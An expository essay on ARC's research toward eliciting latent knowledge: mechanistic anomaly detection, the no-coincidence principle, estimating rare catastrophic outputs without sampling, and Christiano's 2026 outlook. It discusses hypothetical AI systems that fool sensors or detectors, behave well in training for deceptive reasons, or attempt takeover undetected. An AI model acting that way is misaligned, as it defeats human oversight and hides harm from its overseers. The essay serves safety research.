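Suppose the SmartVault's camera and pressure plate each signal a diamond in 90% of ordinary episodes (invented figures). If the signals were independent, they would agree 82% of the time, but the predictor forecasts that they will always agree. Something in the predictor accounts for the difference, and the natural candidate is its representation of the diamond, because both signals depend on whether the diamond is there. An explanation of the agreement could therefore involve that representation without anyone having to say where it is in the network or what form it takes.

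That would be a real gain for ELK, because the direct translator needs a correspondence between two ontologies that ARC had no precise way to specify. An explanation could pick out the diamond by its role as the common cause of what people observe. But this assumes that the explanation exists and that a search can find it. The explanation must also attribute the sensors' agreement to the diamond rather than to some other condition for that agreement, such as a working power supply.

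In late 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the organisation divided its plan for solving ELK into three challenges:

- to define a heuristic argument precisely enough for it to serve as an explanation
- to find sufficiently specific explanations of a model's important behaviours
- to check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation

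ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. It had no simple account of why finding explanations should be tractable, so it called that step a natural candidate for the main technical risk.

Nearly two years later, the definition was still unfinished. ARC had proposed measuring an explanation's quality with a method called surprise accounting, but it described this as an informal framework with many missing details. It was still looking for properties that a formal definition should satisfy. ARC was probably too optimistic about the definition, but its judgement about the main risk has held up. In 2026 Christiano still considered the search for explanations much riskier than the claim that they exist.

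### Detecting an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's main proposal for using explanations to solve ELK. Developers would first find an explanation of why the camera shows a diamond in ordinary episodes. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted picture, and reject the plan if the camera would show a diamond for some other reason.

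Arithmetic has a simple example of one result with two mechanisms. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. The number 341 passes this test too, although it is 11 × 31 and therefore not prime. It passes because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, so 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, and so does 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴. The remainder alone isn't enough to tell 341 from a prime. But somebody who knows that numbers usually pass because they are prime can check whether 341 is prime and find that it passed for an unusual reason.

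The check has to be fast. Factorising a number with thousands of digits may be hopeless, and people can test whether such a number is prime only because mathematicians found methods that don't require factorising it. Nobody has shown that a comparable shortcut exists for every mechanism in a neural network.

Unlike a reporter, a detector of this kind doesn't have to answer questions in human language, so there is no need to train a translator that might turn out to be a human simulator. It only has to distinguish the ordinary cause of a picture from any other cause, which a narrow reporter also had to do to pass ARC's test of causal histories. ARC also hopes to use it to detect deceptive systems, which may behave well in training for a different reason than an aligned system would.

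But unusual mechanisms are often harmless. If a burglar tries a new window and the vault stops them in a new way, the diamond is still safe. The detector would reject this plan if it relied on a very detailed explanation, but with a very loose one, such as "the camera shows a diamond because light reached the lens in the right pattern", it would accept a plan that fools the camera with a photograph. Developers no longer have to choose between two reporters, but they have to decide which differences between mechanisms matter. This is partly the same problem, though it is easier in one respect, because a cautious owner can tolerate rejecting many harmless plans.

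In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, explained why he had become sceptical. The difficulties he describes are quite basic. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders would ask what happens if the AI builds another robot to tamper with the cameras. He would reply that ARC wanted explanations that carry over through delegated actions, but when they asked what this meant, he couldn't answer. He also couldn't tell them what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument is. People usually reached questions like these within minutes, so he doesn't regard them as fine details.

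The robot is a version of the child AI that caused problems for a perfect reporter. An explanation of the picture would have to cover actions that the predictor hasn't predicted in detail. ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to people who want to understand the objections to its plan.

### Whether everything has an explanation

ARC's plan can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour has an explanation, so a counterexample could be a serious obstacle. ARC calls this requirement the no-coincidence principle. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who, according to ARC, asked why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are likely to be true.

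Christiano's evidence in *Returning to ARC* is the history of mathematics and science. Someone might simulate billiard balls and find that they gather at one side of the table, or expect a search algorithm to work 1% of the time and see it work 99% of the time. Christiano thinks people have eventually understood essentially every such result well enough to predict it approximately from how the system works. He writes that when physicists meet an unexplained phenomenon, they keep assigning graduate students to it until it makes sense.

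The principle still leaves room for luck. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 input bits, and mean propagation gives an estimate that the output is 1 half the time. The true figure is 49%. If the circuit's 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were like independent coin flips, their average would typically differ from one half by about

0.5 / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000000004

and a difference of 0.01 is more than twenty trillion times as large. It needs an explanation, and the explanation may be that only the first ten bits affect the output. There are then just 1,024 different cases, an average over them typically differs from one half by about 0.016, and 49% is unremarkable. It is part of the circuit's structure that 90 bits don't matter. The remaining difference is chance, and an estimator can discover it only by checking the cases.

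The historical evidence is good but biased, because people choose phenomena simple enough to notice and study by hand, and those are probably the easiest to explain. A network with trillions of parameters may contain behaviours that nobody would have found by hand. Christiano accepts that such a network is far beyond anything mathematicians have attempted, but he expects it to differ from other computational systems only in complexity.

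Facts that a network learns from data are also hard for the principle to handle. ARC gives the example of the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. The rules of the game determine this value, but the only explanation for a network's weights may be that they match an average over many games. Much of what the SmartVault's predictor learns would be similar, since the behavior of thieves can't be deduced from logic. ARC wants an account of explanation that can handle such cases, and lists finding one as an open subproblem.

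In 2021, ARC asked how people could understand a system that thinks in alien concepts. The no-coincidence principle replaces part of that question with a claim about computation that doesn't mention people. This claim is cleaner, and one convincing counterexample could prove ARC wrong about it. But even if the principle is true, it would establish only that explanations exist, not which part of an explanation is about the diamond.

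### How much a system has to explain

Even if an explanation exists, it could be impractical to find. In 2024 ARC thought it would probably be too hard to find high-quality explanations for every aspect of a model's behaviour. It wanted to concentrate on behaviours with potentially catastrophic consequences, and called the problem of dividing the effort "capacity allocation". Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a plan in which a measure of quality would capture how important each thing is to explain, and an algorithm with limited resources would build up the explanation piece by piece. He considers capacity allocation crucial for explaining anything interesting, but thinks it "seems extremely hard, and we don't know how to do it".

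Gaps in an explanation would cause an anomaly detector to raise false alarms. Suppose the explanation covers the mechanisms behind 99% of ordinary episodes because the rest are impractical to include. The detector will then flag the other 1% along with any real tampering, since it has no explanation for either. If one plan in 10,000 involves tampering, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Developers could reject every flagged plan, but they couldn't tell from an alarm whether anything was wrong.

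ARC has since become more ambitious. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reply from ARC's side says it wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding and expects to handle larger models by using more computation rather than leaving out detail. ARC is prepared to give up any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. According to the reply, ARC wants to capture all the structure a model has learned. The model's behaviour also contains an enormous amount of unstructured detail, which an estimator can approximate more closely as it gets more time.

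This could remove much of the allocation problem, but only if complete explanations are short. ARC requires them to be no larger than the network, up to a constant factor. It argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have non-redundant structure much larger than the object itself. So ARC has answered one of Matolcsi's objections partly by relying more on the no-coincidence principle.

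### Estimating a network without sampling

ARC's most recent restatement began with rare failures. In low probability estimation, researchers try to estimate how often a model will produce an unlikely output. They could search for an input that causes the output, but this might be infeasible, for example if the model does something dangerous only when a cryptographic hash of its input has a particular value. A heuristic argument could treat the hash as random and estimate the probability without finding such an input.

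ARC tried this on small transformer language models in 2024. It reported that a method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than naive sampling but not better than searching for inputs that cause the rare output. ARC still expects such searches to fail in some cases.

In 2025 ARC made sampling its main benchmark. ARC starts from a simple plan for alignment in which developers build a detector C that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. One optimiser searches for kinds of input that make the model M cause catastrophes, while training changes M to prevent them. The developers need to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over many inputs x, but if catastrophes are rare, random inputs will almost never cause one.

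Understanding the structure can help enormously. Suppose that C returns 1 only if three independent conditions hold, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

It would take about 10¹⁸ sampled inputs to see one catastrophe, but only about three million to roughly estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

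ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture about what explanations can always achieve. Let M be any network that outputs a number. Running it on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an estimate whose expected squared error is Var(M)/N, where Var(M) is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that an estimator with a suitable explanation can match this:

running time ≤ constant × N × (time to run M once)

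squared error ≤ Var(M) / N

The estimator also has to be mechanistic, which ARC doesn't formally define. Roughly, it has to deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose an explanation suggests that the average output is 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because its explanation contains no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

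This first version of the conjecture has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the right answer. ARC closes it by giving the network an extra input, the context. The estimator has to do as well as sampling, averaged over random contexts, and an explanation of limited length can't list the answers for all of them.

A method that did no better than sampling would not detect a one-in-a-quintillion catastrophe. ARC's goal is only to do at least as well as sampling on every network, because some networks have little structure to exploit. It hopes that a mechanistic method that meets this goal will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

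The most useful version of the conjecture includes a way to find the explanation. One algorithm trains the network, while another observes the training and builds an explanation in at most about the same time. ARC considers the resulting 100% increase in computation small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. This relaxes the 2021 requirement that a strategy need only slightly more computation than unsafe training.

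One commenter on Christiano's return called the programme a bet on P = NP, the unproved and widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The reply was that the programme might well fail but has little to do with P = NP. The training version of the conjecture supports this reply, because the explainer has access to the search that produced the network and doesn't have to explain an arbitrary program from scratch.

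### What the new goal has achieved

*Competing with sampling* describes 2025 as ARC's fastest year of conceptual and theoretical progress since its author first joined as an intern in 2022. ARC had already been trying to make mechanistic estimates, but it now had a standard for when they were good enough. The outside explainer *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* similarly values the work for trying to set a clear goal for interpretability.

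One of ARC's results concerns networks with random weights. It considered multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass numbers through a series of layers, and estimated their average output by cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that include means, variances and covariances, as well as more complicated relationships among three or more variables. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and estimates those of each layer from the layer before. If a layer has n units and the method has to compete with N samples, it tracks relationships among up to roughly d variables, where d is the largest whole number with

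nᵈ < N

For 1,000 units and ten million samples, d would be 2, so the method would mainly track means and pairwise relationships.

The method in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) significantly outperforms sampling on wide networks. It is a form of an algorithm from the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, but ARC says its new goal led it to the details that made the estimates accurate. This is good evidence that the restatement helped ARC make progress. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC invited others to improve on its algorithms, with prizes totaling at least $100,000. Contestants can measure an estimate's error and running time, whereas the judges of the ELK prize had to decide whether an imagined failure was plausible.

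Random networks have not learned anything, though. ARC compares the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction, and in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* it expects trained networks to be much harder. By the end of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work there, because the relationships it drops may be the largest ones. A 2026 reply from ARC's side says that ARC still can't explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that success on a set of tiny models called AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

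Even complete success at estimation would leave the problem of the SmartVault. If a plan fools the detector C, then C returns 0, and a perfect estimate of C's average will be reassuring and wrong. ARC treats this as mostly a separate issue and sketches its answer in a footnote. The answer is mechanistic anomaly detection. Let A(x) be 1 if the detector returns 0 for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Training would then minimise the average of

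max{C(M(x)), A(x)}

so that a hidden catastrophe counts as badly as a visible one.

According to the footnote, the detector must also be robust enough that the model can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. In the vault example, this means the SmartVault can't fool the cameras by accident. In 2021 ARC was unwilling to rely on better sensors. The new plan needs good cameras, though not perfect ones, so ARC has moved some of the difficulty into engineering that it once hoped to avoid.

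### Where ARC stands in 2026

ARC's website lists outperforming random sampling as its current work. It describes mechanistic explanations as the most promising approach to a broader agenda, which it refers readers to the 2021 analysis of ELK to understand. ELK therefore remains part of the purpose of ARC's research, but it is no longer the problem its researchers work on day to day. This change was already visible in 2024, when ARC listed ELK as one of two central subproblems, alongside keeping AI systems aligned on unfamiliar inputs.

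When Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, he described the agenda as two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, applying the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. The 10% isn't directly comparable to the 25–50% he gave in 2021, because that estimate had no deadline and concerned a different goal.

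Christiano regards ARC's work as a backup in case existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He gives that a 20–30% chance and thinks ARC has the most promising single plan for it. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the technical bet is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. In 2021, ARC had no comparable test of whether its approach to ELK was failing.

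In his replies to commenters, he also describes what remains of ELK. ARC is working on computational phenomena, which have precise definitions, and plans to move on to observable phenomena, such as what a camera shows. The philosophically tangled part, he says, is pointing to latent structure that has no good definition. He would like to say that the presence of a diamond is the property that causes certain observable regularities. He has some thoughts about why this should work, but admits that it is "far from a complete story". He writes that ARC hasn't spent much time on this lately because he expects the bottleneck to be the ability to find explanations at all.

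Some questions wouldn't require the missing part. Christiano suggests asking for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator has no term for "trying". He thinks reliable answers would give ARC most of what it wants, and that getting them would mean solving the core difficulties of alignment. But a takeover that no investigation would uncover would still get a low probability. This is the SmartVault problem again, with a more careful human. A thorough investigation finds much more than a glance at a video, but ELK was meant to solve the cases it would still miss.

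A commenter pressed Christiano on the same point. A mechanism that reliably detects what developers have labelled "diamond" might track real diamonds, pictures of diamonds, or the labellers' habits. If it tracks the labellers' habits, it is close to a human simulator, and explaining how it works wouldn't turn it into a translator.

Another commenter doubted that a complete explanation could ever identify what matters for alignment. In their view, alignment is a relation between a model, what people want, and what happens in the world, so nothing inside the model determines which of its features are relevant. They accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about limited properties, such as whether a system has concealed information. The objection is therefore weaker against narrow elicitation, which involves questions about diamonds and cameras rather than whether an action served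 somebody's purposes. But someone still has to connect those questions to the network, and ARC isn't currently trying to do this.

ARC has good reason to leave that connection until later, since there is little point in deciding how to use explanations that nobody can find. But this order is risky if time is short. In his September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano writes that rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He thinks full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.
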